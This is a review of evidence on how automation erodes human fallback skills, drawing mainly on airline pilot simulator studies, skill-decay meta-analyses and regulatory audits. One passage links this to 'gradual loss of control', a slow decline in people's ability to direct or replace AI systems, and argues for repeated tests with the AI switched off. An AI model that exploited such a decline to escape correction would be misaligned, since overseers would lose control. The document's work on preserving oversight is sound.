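# Measuring the loss of human fallback skills under automation

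## What fallback capacity is and how automation can wear it down

Fallback capacity is the ability of the available people to do a specified task to a specified standard, in time, when the automation that normally does it is missing or wrong. Airlines depend on it when an autopilot disconnects, as do hospitals whose doctors use software to help find tumours and companies whose staff review AI-written code. Engineers and psychologists have worried for more than forty years that automation weakens this ability, because people lose practice at tasks they no longer do. The direct way to find out is an unaided test, which measures how well people do the task with the automation switched off or withheld.

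On 11 September 2021, a Boeing 737 with 67 passengers was approaching Aberdeen in cloud, on autopilot, when the controller told the crew to break off the approach, climb to 3,000 feet and turn left. Twelve seconds later the autopilot disengaged and the commander flew by hand. The aircraft climbed almost to 3,000 feet, then sank for 57 seconds to 1,565 feet above the ground before the crew got it climbing again. Nobody was hurt, but the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2022) concluded that the crew had probably become overloaded and had not noticed the descent.

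The commander had 15,490 hours of flying experience, and the co-pilot was making only their fourth flight in nearly eleven months. The AAIB judged that a lack of recent flying had probably combined with an unexpectedly large increase in thrust and the controller's changes of heading to overload the crew, even though both pilots had done numerous simulator sessions in the meantime. The pandemic had taken away much of their flying practice, so the incident is not evidence that autopilots erode skill.

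The incident does illustrate how much the phrase "able to take over" leaves unspecified. The task was to climb away from the runway on two engines, starting at 2,250 feet. This airline's crews mostly practised such climbs from lower down, often on one engine or with the autopilot flying. The standard was to level off at 3,000 feet and hold about 200 knots. The two pilots in the cockpit that day had seconds to respond. They had their instruments and the controller's instructions, but no view outside. Fallback capacity depends on all of these conditions. A pilot who could have flown the manoeuvre well only after a week of refresher training did not have the capacity this flight needed.

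### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation undermines an operator's ability to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants. In her argument, a designer sees the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. But the machine now does the routine work that used to give the operator practice.

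Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around its target. The ability to judge how far to move a control, and when, deteriorates without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell a fault in the plant from the effect of a clumsy correction. By the time the operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than usual.

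Diagnostic skill declines in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Former manual operators were the first to monitor automated plants, and Bainbridge reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation could not be expected to have.

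The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, but cautioned that no one can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge also noted limits to the argument. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it and nobody has to take over skillfully. If alarms are frequent, the operator gets practice anyway. The problem is worst when reliable automation controls something that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in the air.

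All this is reasoning, with a few studies cited. Bainbridge did not measure anyone's skill before and after automation, and the paper does not say how fast skill fades.

### What people forget first

Researchers on military and space training had already been measuring forgetting for decades. In a study published in 1960 and again in 1971, which aviation researchers still cite, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups to fly on instruments, one for five trials and the other for ten, and retested them after 120 days. Gawron (2019) reports in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, that both groups lost more on procedures than on continuous control of the aircraft, and that emergency procedures were among the worst affected. The group with more training stayed ahead throughout. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues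 (2014) tested Boeing 747 pilots with the automation switched off. They concluded that pilots can keep well-learned hand-eye skills with occasional practice, but have to practise cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them.

Sitterley and Berge found much the same in a 1972 study of simulated spaceflight, which Gawron also reviews. Continuous control of the vehicle held up fairly well for three months without practice. Procedural performance had dropped strongly after one month and fell sharply again at four.

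One explanation for why people retain manual control skills better than procedures is that continuous tasks involve more repetition. A person steering along a course makes the same kind of correction hundreds of times in a session, and so keeps practising long after becoming competent, whereas someone following a checklist performs each step only once per run. Each moment in a continuous task also prompts the next, while someone following a procedure has to recall separate steps in order. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a test of fixed steps picks up small lapses that a tracking score masks. Judgement about unusual situations is at a further disadvantage, according to Bainbridge, because people need to use that knowledge often to retrieve it quickly, and unusual situations are rare.

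In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 results from studies in which adults learned something, stopped using it and took a second test. They measured the loss as *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. Overall, *d* was −0.95, a drop of nearly one standard deviation. It was −0.75 for physical tasks and −1.15 for cognitive ones.

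For gaps of more than a year, Arthur and colleagues give a *d* of −1.4 in their abstract, but their detailed results show −1.27, from only three data points. They mistakenly explain the −1.4 as performance at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, though *d* does not measure the share of the skill that remains. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.4 means that the average person after the gap scored lower than about 92 percent of people did at the end of training.

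The losses also did not grow steadily with time. They were −1.01 after a gap of one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months and −1.39 after three to six months, presumably because each bracket holds different studies of different tasks. Half of all the results came from gaps of a week or less. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people forget, but it is a poor guide to how fast. Arthur and colleagues had expected skill at continuous tasks to last longer, but it showed the greater loss (−1.04, against −0.71 for tasks with fixed steps). They attribute this to the fact that most of the continuous tasks in the sample were cognitive ones, such as problem solving. That is plausible, but it means that the evidence for hand-eye skills lasting longer comes more from individual experiments than from the pooled figures.

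A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), does estimate how fast skills decay, using 1,344 effect sizes. People who did not use a skill lost half of what training had added after about 6.5 months if the test scored accuracy, and after about 13 months if it scored speed. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation on the same body of research, uses "procedural" for learned physical actions and excludes reciting the steps of a procedure. The estimates therefore cover the skills that supposedly last.

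Workplace estimates show less decay. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear relation with the length of the gap. Because the estimates vary so much, an organisation has to measure the rate of decay for its own task and cannot look it up.

A bigger difference between these studies and automation is that the studies stopped practice, while automation usually only reduces it. Casner and colleagues point out that airline pilots can still turn the autopilot off now and then, and that they are supposed to keep track of what the automation does, which exercises some of the same thinking. How much this protects their skills is uncertain, but a 1967 study by Caines and Danoff, summarised by Gawron, is discouraging. It compared military pilots who flew only to stay proficient with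 pilots who flew as their job. The first group had more deficiencies, especially in tasks that combined rapid information with hand control, and pilots who had spent two years or more on proficiency flying did worse than those who had spent less.

### Four problems that look alike

A person can fail to take over from an automated system without having lost any skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish an expert who has not been following the situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has declined. Research on medical training adds people who never learned the skill. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call this never-skilling and use deskilling, or skill atrophy, only for decline through disuse.

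An incident at London Stansted in March 2024 shows that a poor takeover may have little to do with skill. After a manually flown climb away from the runway, the co-pilot passed control to the commander, who did not realise that the autopilot was off. The aircraft sank about 550 feet before either pilot noticed. The AAIB traced this partly to an incorrect handover procedure. Even a skilled commander will not correct the flight path while believing that the autopilot is flying. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has lost track of the situation takes over slowly or poorly. Bainbridge had noticed that manual operators prepared to take over by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

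Automation bias can occur without a person having to take over from the machine. While the machine is running, the person follows its wrong advice or overlooks a problem it fails to flag. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI agents face this bias along with lost awareness and fading skill. These supervisors approve one request after another until they do it by reflex. The position paper draws on other people's studies, and it makes a stronger case that each problem exists than for how much each contributes.

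Telling these problems apart matters in practice because their remedies differ. Refresher training helps with atrophy but does little for a pilot who was never told that the autopilot was off. According to research that Gan and Gan cite, training and instructions have not prevented automation bias, even in experts. The table lists tests that would distinguish the four problems.

| Problem | Test | Result that points to it |
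|---|---|---|
| Skill atrophy | The same people take the same unaided test before the automation arrives and at intervals afterwards, with a full briefing each time | They used to meet the standard and no longer do |
| Never-skilling | Newcomers who trained with the machine take an unaided test alongside newcomers who trained without it | The first group has never met the standard; the second group meets it |
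| Automation bias | People judge comparable cases with and without the machine, and the tester plants errors in the machine's advice | They catch errors when working alone and miss them when the machine is wrong |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | People take over suddenly after a spell of monitoring, then do the same task after a full briefing | They do badly at first and well once they know the situation |

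A single unaided score cannot separate atrophy from never-skilling, because both produce a low mark. Telling them apart requires a record of earlier skill, and few organisations test their staff before automation arrives. Real cases also combine these problems. At Aberdeen, nobody had measured how well the two pilots flew this manoeuvre before the pandemic, and the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the flight before investigators began work.

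### Capacity as a stock

Fallback capacity is a state variable, a quantity that describes a system's condition now and, together with what happens next, determines its condition later. In Gan and Gan's account, future capacity equals the current capacity that survives plus whatever practice and training add.

Suppose a team scores 100 on an unaided test and keeps nine-tenths of its skill each year. If daily work and training together add 10 points a year, the score stays at 100. Now automation takes over most of the daily work, and the yearly addition falls to 2. The score drops to 92 in the first year, which looks harmless, then to about 85, then 78, and continues towards 20, where the yearly loss would also be 2. A fixed rate of loss is a simplification, and it does not fit the spaceflight results well, since they show a second sharp drop at four months. But under any version of this accounting,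 a team's capacity cannot be judged from this year's hours of practice alone, because two teams with identical practice can have started from very different levels.

Performance with the machine running is an even weaker measure of fallback skill. If software catches 95 of every 100 errors and a reviewer looks for the rest, a reviewer who can find 80 percent of errors unaided will catch 4 of the remaining 5, for a joint score of 99. One who can find only 20 percent will catch 1, for a joint score of 96. (This assumes that the errors the software misses are no harder to find than the others.) Without the software they would score 80 and 20, so working with it shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 3, which is small enough that chance could hide it in a modest sample.

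The joint score can even rise while the reviewer's skill declines. If the reviewer slips from 80 percent to 20 while the software improves from 95 to 99, the joint score goes from 99 to 99.2. A manager who watched only that number would see steady improvement while the fallback mostly disappeared.

The same blind spot matters for what some AI researchers call gradual loss of control, a slow decline in people's ability to direct or replace the AI systems they depend on. Such a decline could happen without any accident or takeover to reveal it, so people would have to look for it in measurements repeated over years, including tests with the AI switched off.

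## Airline pilots tested without their automation

An airliner has several layers of automation, and an unaided test can remove one or all of them. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director shows the pilot on the main display which way to steer, but doesn't move the controls itself. The flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's progress along it and draws it on a map. An alerting system monitors the instruments and engines for faults. Flying on "raw data" means flying without the autopilot or flight director and working out each correction from the basic readings of attitude, speed, height and course.

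In a 2014 experiment, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers (co-pilots), with different layers of automation removed. The pilots were paid volunteers who had flown 17,844 hours on average, 623 of them in the past year, though little of that recent time was without automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes turned the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, leaving the flight director on. Two sometimes turned off both, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

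The experiment took about five hours per pilot. It used a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and routes around Memphis, where most of the pilots had never flown. The pilot under test did all the flying. Another 747 pilot, working with the researchers, sat in the second seat and did routine tasks on request, but offered no advice and pointed out no mistakes. The results therefore describe what one person could do, whereas in an ordinary cockpit the second pilot might have caught some of the errors.

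### Flying by hand

For the test of hand-eye skill, the flight computer still stored the route. The pilots flew it with full automation, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand using raw data. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale.

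During the arrival, the 16 pilots had a total of 48 course assignments in each flying condition. They missed one on raw data and none in the other conditions. Altitude errors rose from 1 in 48 on full automation to 5 in 48 in each hand-flown condition. Speed errors rose from 4 on full automation to 11 with the flight director and 7 on raw data. On the approach to the runway, one pilot flying on raw data strayed fully off the centreline beam and two strayed off the descent beam. The pilots quickly noticed these deviations and broke off the approach.

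Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact, if a little rusty. None of the differences during the arrival and approach reached statistical significance, but speed and altitude errors were about two to five times as common by hand, and a study of only 16 pilots can easily miss a real difference of that size. The researchers suspected that some of these errors came from using the autothrottle without the autopilot, a combination pilots may not fully understand. They also found no link between recent practice and performance, but only two pilots practised on raw data, so the experiment was very unlikely to reveal one.

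The climb after an abandoned landing was harder. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other, a statistically significant difference. It is unclear which condition was worse, because Casner and colleagues list the 12 errors under raw data in their table but write in the text that the flight director condition was worse. Werfelman's summary for aviation professionals, *Use It or Lose It* (2015), repeats both versions.

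### Navigating without the computer

In the navigation test, the pilots flew without the flight computer and used VORs, which are radio beacons on the ground. A pilot tunes a beacon, selects a course and follows a needle. The pilot also has to notice when the plane reaches each point along the route and set up the next leg, which the flight computer normally does automatically.

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon and set the course to it, 15 reached it, and nobody missed a speed assignment. Errors were more common later in the exercise. Four pilots did not set the final approach course printed on their chart and flew two nautical miles or more to the east of the missed approach point, where a crew that cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Three others announced that point at least three miles too early or too late, so 7 of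 the 16 got it wrong. Six did not fly the published heading after giving up the landing, and three went below the minimum altitude. One pilot completed the exercise without an error.

The altitude errors are the most revealing. Four pilots missed a total of five altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, after reading the correct altitude from the chart and saying it aloud. This looks more like losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next than like forgetting how to use a VOR. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track means building a mental picture, relying on it and updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

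The size of the problem is much less certain than its existence. Six of the 16 pilots, or 37.5 percent, flew the wrong heading, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 15 percent, a group of 16 would include six or more such pilots only about once in forty tries. If it were 65 percent, a group with six or fewer would be about equally rare. Even this range assumes a random sample, and the 16 pilots were volunteers.

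### Three hidden faults

The researchers then switched off the alerting system's warnings and introduced three instrument faults, all without telling the pilots. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator gave incorrect readings while others in the cockpit stayed correct. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading false.

All 16 pilots noticed and remarked on the altimeter and airspeed problems, and 15 on the heading problem. Only eleven checked the other altimeters, and only ten checked the other heading indicators. Twelve followed the bad altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although the flight director's guidance contradicted it. Six followed the bad heading indicator off course. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters went off altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. Thirteen pilots eventually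 diagnosed the altimeter fault, and nine diagnosed the heading fault.

In the third problem, the cockpit had no reliable airspeed reading, so pilots could not solve it by comparing instruments. They had to disregard the speed readings and set a known combination of nose angle and power. Instead, 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to stalling, went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings. The others had 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10 and 13.

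Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover a few familiar failures and leave pilots unprepared for others. It is harder to tell whether these results show atrophy. Thirteen of the pilots said they had received considerable training of this kind early on, so the other three may never have had the skill. Nobody knows how well any of the 16 would have handled a blocked airspeed system at the start of their careers.

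The conclusion that hand-eye skills outlast cognitive ones has a related weakness, since the pilots had not practised the two equally. Most of them sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, which keeps the hands in practice if not the eyes, while none ever navigated by VOR alone. The pilots did keep course well on raw data, which few of them practised, and this supports the view that hand-eye skills are durable. But an experiment comparing how fast the two kinds of skill fade would need equal disuse of both.

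### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, except during the instrument faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time on full automation, 11.7 percent when flying by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent when flying on raw data. In the navigation test, the rate fell from 20 percent with the flight computer to 5 percent without it.

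Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation, *r*, was .56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in errors associated with mind wandering, about 31 percent. The correlation between mind wandering across the whole session and the number of stall warnings was .76, or about 58 percent of the variation. Both estimates are imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots. The 95 percent intervals run from about .09 to .83 for navigation errors and from .42 to .91 for stall warnings. A few pilots with very many stall warnings could also account for much of the second correlation.

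Casner and colleagues interpret these correlations as a sign that pilots' thinking skills atrophy when they daydream while the computer navigates, instead of following along and rehearsing those skills. This may be right, but the researchers measured thoughts during one day in a simulator, and atrophy would come from habits over years. Mind-wandering that day could also have caused errors directly, which would be the out-of-the-loop problem and not atrophy. Or the causation could be reversed, if pilots stopped concentrating because they had lost track of the exercise. Tiredness or indifference to a simulator test could also have caused both the mind-wandering and the errors.

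Mind wandering had no significant correlation with hand-flying errors, which counts slightly against the last explanation, because pilots who were careless at everything should have made more of those errors too. But hand-flying errors were rare, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. A better test would randomly assign some pilots to monitor the automation actively for several months and others to keep their usual habits, then switch it off for everyone.

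### Hand-flown approaches at a European airline

The other main body of evidence concerns one manoeuvre, a hand-flown approach on an instrument landing system. The system guides aircraft to the runway with two radio beams. The localizer marks the runway's centreline, and the glide slope marks the descent path, usually at three degrees. In the cockpit, a pointer for each beam slides along a scale marked in dots.

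On the Airbus displays in these experiments, one dot corresponds to about 0.8 degrees of sideways error or 0.4 degrees of vertical error. The beams narrow towards the runway, so one dot represents fewer feet of error as the aircraft gets closer. On a three-degree path, one dot too high is about 130 feet when the aircraft is 1,000 feet up, and about 27 feet when it is 200 feet up. European licensing rules and the airline's own manuals required pilots to stay within one dot on both scales.

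Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, had the airline choose pilots at random and roster them for the test as part of their duties. Volunteers for this kind of study tend to be pilots who fly well, so random selection removes a bias that the NASA experiment could not. (Two captains fell ill, and volunteers replaced them.)

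The researchers deliberately compared pilots at two extremes. The 27 long-haul captains, who flew the Airbus A340, were 50 years old on average and had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers, who flew the A320, were 30 on average and had made 16.6 landings in the same period. The sessions ran at night to resemble an early-morning arrival. Each pilot abandoned a first approach, as scripted. The autopilot and flight director then failed, and the pilot flew the second approach on raw data.

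Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the one-dot limit on at least one beam, compared with two of the 30 first officers. That difference alone could be luck, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time if the nine failures were unrelated to group. The average errors are better evidence because they reflect every pilot's whole approach, not just whether the worst moment crossed the limit. The captains' average error was about two and a half times the first officers' on the localizer and more than twice theirs on the glide slope. The captains also varied much more, with some flying very well and others poorly enough to fail a licence check.

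The comparison does not separate several possible causes. The captains were twenty years older than the first officers and twenty years further from flight school. They also flew a different aircraft, which was more than four times as heavy. In their most recent simulator sessions, the captains had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, clarified some of this by adding the two groups in between, long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, for a total of 126 pilots.

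| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (A320) | 39 | 30.1 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 30 | 43.0 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers (A340) | 28 | 36.4 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 29 | 49.8 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The strongest predictor of accuracy was the fleet, with long-haul pilots less accurate than short-haul pilots. Age and rank had only minor effects. Had age or time since flight school been the main cause, the long-haul first officers should have flown better than the short-haul captains, who were almost seven years older. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice matters more than total experience or time since flight school.

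The larger study is not an independent replication. Its data came from experiments in 2011 and 2013, and its 126 pilots probably include the 57 from the smaller study. It also has the same most awkward problem, which is that every long-haul pilot flew the A340 and every short-haul pilot flew the A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and licensing limits are the same for both, but the A340 approaches the runway faster, at about 154 knots against 137, and is less agile.

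*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) examined how the same 126 pilots had moved the controls. It distinguished pilots who corrected constantly, and so wavered around the beam, from pilots who held a steady path and accepted a small offset. On the glide slope, 78 percent of short-haul approach segments showed constant correction, against 57 percent of long-haul ones. Yet the long-haul pilots moved the sidestick more, and more often in two directions at once, which flight instructors advise against on these aircraft. This extra movement, and the instruction to fly as accurately as possible, count against the explanation that long-haul pilots accepted some error to save effort.

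One would expect a rusty pilot to work harder for a worse result, but a good pilot in a less responsive aircraft might do the same. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar accept that they cannot separate these two explanations for the stick movements. Having the same pilots fly both aircraft would have helped.

### Recent practice on a single aircraft type

For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Matthew Ebbatson tested 66 volunteers from a low-fares airline in the UK. They all flew the Boeing 737, which avoided the problem of comparing pilots of different aircraft. The volunteers ranged from new first officers to training captains with nearly 18,000 hours. In the previous month they had flown between zero and ten approaches mainly by hand, three on average. The main experiment also appeared as a journal article in 2010.

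The pilots flew a difficult approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle off. At the bottom of the approach they could not see the runway and had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner rated the flying of 78 percent of the pilots as desirable and that of 22 percent as tolerable, meaning not necessarily dangerous but not an example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and almost always agreed. All 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check, so they had warmed up and probably flew better than they usually would.

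Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (*r* = −.44 between practice and variation in speed, controlling for total hours). Speed control matters on an approach because an aircraft that gets too slow can stall or land heavily.

Ebbatson argues more broadly that recent practice outweighs practice over a whole career, partly because recent practice correlated significantly with twelve measures of flying and long-term manual experience with only six. However, Ebbatson used a two-sided test for long-term experience but a one-sided test for recent practice, which looks only for an effect in the expected direction and so reaches significance more easily. With two-sided tests for both, recent practice correlates significantly with five measures and long-term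 experience with six. The link between recent practice and how closely pilots held their speed remains significant, with a probability of about 0.3 percent of arising by chance if there were no real link, though it was one of dozens of correlations that Ebbatson examined. Long-term experience had no such link with how closely pilots held their speed or path, but it correlated with smaller control movements, mainly during the climb away on one engine.

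Ebbatson's design also cannot rule out that skill leads to practice, because pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may well do it more. Pilots interviewed for the thesis said they risked straying outside the airline's tolerances if they turned the automation off, but expected their manual flying to get worse if they left it on.

### How well pilots judge themselves

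*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes a study in which Michael Gillen, an airline captain, compared pilots' confidence with their flying performance. He first wrote it up as a master's thesis in 2008. Thirty pilots at US airlines flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing: a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, a holding pattern, a landing approach and a missed approach. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence and 3 was the level of a basic instrument rating.

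The average grade for each of the five manoeuvres was below the licence standard. Takeoffs scored highest, at 3.2, and holding patterns lowest, at under 2.4. Holding means flying a racetrack-shaped circuit while waiting, and pilots almost never do it on raw data. Yet in a survey, 53 percent of the pilots strongly agreed and 47 percent somewhat agreed that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach using only raw data.

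Gillen concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence. This is partly fair, but the statement did not mention the licence standard, so a pilot who could get through the manoeuvres at the basic level would have been right to agree with it. Seventy-nine percent of the pilots also agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined, close to the 77 percent of Ebbatson's pilots who thought automation had weakened their manual flying. Pilots seem to know that their skills have declined but not by how much, so surveying them is a poor substitute for testing them.

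Gillen also compared 12 pilots of widebody aircraft, who make few landings, with 18 pilots of narrowbody aircraft, who make many, and found no significant difference. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar cite the study among those that their own short-haul and long-haul results confirm, but on this point the results conflict. Groups this small would reliably reveal only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, and a five-point grade is coarse. Gillen suggests that the widebody pilots' greater experience of older aircraft offset the narrowbody pilots' more recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that recent practice matters more than experience makes that explanation less convincing.

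### Did manual control survive or not?

The pilots in NASA's experiment seemed to have kept their manual control skills, while the European long-haul pilots seemed to have lost some of theirs. The experiments differed in almost every respect.

| Experiment | Pilots | Task | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 volunteers, Boeing 747 | Arrival, approach and missed approach | Course needle at the end of its scale, 10 knots or 300 feet | The same pilots with more and less automation |
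| Haslbeck and colleagues (2014) | 57, almost all chosen at random, Airbus A340 and A320 | One approach on raw data | More than one dot off either beam, and average error | Long-haul captains and short-haul first officers |
| Ebbatson | 66 volunteers, Boeing 737 | Approach and missed approach on one engine | Examiner's rating and flight data | Pilots with more and less recent manual flying |
| Gillen | 30, mixed aircraft | Five manoeuvres on raw data | Check pilot's grade | Grades and the licence standard |

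Much of the conflict comes from the scoring. The end of the course scale is usually two dots from the centre, so NASA's pilots could be twice as far off the beam as the European ones before it counted as an error. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the European short-haul pilots' typical localizer error was 0.12 to 0.15 dots, depending on their style of flying. The long-haul pilots' error was about twice as large, at 0.24 to 0.28 dots, but on average still well within limits. NASA's method would have recorded almost no errors in either group.

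The raw failure rates are also broadly consistent. Two of NASA's 16 pilots went fully off the glide slope on raw data. The sample is so small that the true rate could be about 2 to 38 percent, a range that includes the 26 percent of long-haul captains who broke the stricter limit. If anything, two full deflections among 16 experienced volunteers is worse than "mostly intact" suggests.

The researchers also asked different questions. Casner and colleagues asked whether pilots could still do the job, and Haslbeck and colleagues asked whether less practised pilots did it less well than others. The answer to both can be yes. The first question matters more for fallback capacity, but average performance is not enough to answer it. An airline whose long-haul captains fly acceptably on average still has a problem if a quarter of them do not, because the automation may fail on any of their flights.

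None of these researchers tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so none directly observed a decline. They inferred it from differences between pilots or from the skills pilots must once have had to get a licence. Ebbatson's speed result is the best evidence that recent practice helps, because it does not depend on comparing different aircraft. Haslbeck and colleagues also cite a 1995 experiment by Veillette, in which airline pilots accustomed to automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than pilots of conventional aircraft. These results make some loss of manual flying skill likely, but they do not show how fast it happens.

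In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, a review that proposes a training programme, Leonidov (2025) wrongly credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive flying skills declined by about 30 percent over four months without practice. The review uses this figure to set a forgetting curve. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they did not measure any decline over time. The 30 percent in their article is the share of variation in navigation errors associated with mind wandering, and the four months come from the much older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer.

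### When airlines stopped flying

The pandemic grounded thousands of pilots in 2020, leaving them out of practice for a reason other than automation. Because they stopped doing the whole job, including monitoring, radio calls and teamwork, their loss of skill is likely to overstate what automation does to a pilot who still flies every week.

Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched a US database of incident reports for cases involving a lack of pilot proficiency, and found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the following eight (Fortune, 2021). All concerned landings. In one, the pilot approached the runway too high and admitted to feeling less comfortable than usual. A split of one to ten is unlikely to be chance, and since airlines were flying much less, the rate per flight must have risen by more than the count. But pilots file these reports themselves.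 In 2020 pilots were thinking about lost practice, and some may have blamed it for mistakes they would earlier have explained differently.

*The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* surveyed 234 pilots who had been grounded. The pilots expected their manual flying to get worse, and found it hard to keep studying when they did not know how long the grounding would last. Their expectation is plausible, since Gillen's and Ebbatson's pilots were also aware of a decline, but it does not measure their skill. Simulator scores from before and after the grounding would be far more useful, and airlines should have many of them because they test their pilots regularly.

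Training managers who saw pilots return were not very worried about their handling skills. According to Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, a report on industry workshops, a few weeks or even months away do not create a problem for a very experienced pilot with good handling skills, and less than one full simulator session corrects any decline. This fits the NASA finding that manual control is durable, and suggests that any lost skill may return quickly. However, this is a professional impression that covers only the pilots least likely to have trouble.

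Less experienced pilots may be more vulnerable. EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021), a review by the European Union's aviation regulator of skills lost through lack of recent practice, warns that these pilots lose manual skills more readily because they have built up less muscle memory. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had learned to fly on raw data thoroughly before they came to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues cautioned that their finding that hand-flying skills last may no longer hold if airlines cut back that early training.

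## How aviation and nuclear regulators count practice and test operators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a short safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002), in January 2013, before Casner's or Haslbeck's simulator results appeared. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of the autopilot and autothrottle could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low. It did not specify how much hand-flying pilots should do or ask airlines to report how much they did.

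The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint government and industry body, made 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to NBAA (2014), the US business aviation association, the group used worldwide data from accidents, incidents and normal flights, and interviewed manufacturers, operators and training organisations. The group linked the rise in handling errors to weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills, and recommended that the FAA develop standards and guidance for practice, training and checks.

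### What the auditors found

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and that it had no process to ensure they stayed proficient. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

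The auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Because the sample was so small, the share among all 81 could be anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. The audit is therefore better evidence that the FAA lacked this information than of how many airlines had done this analysis.

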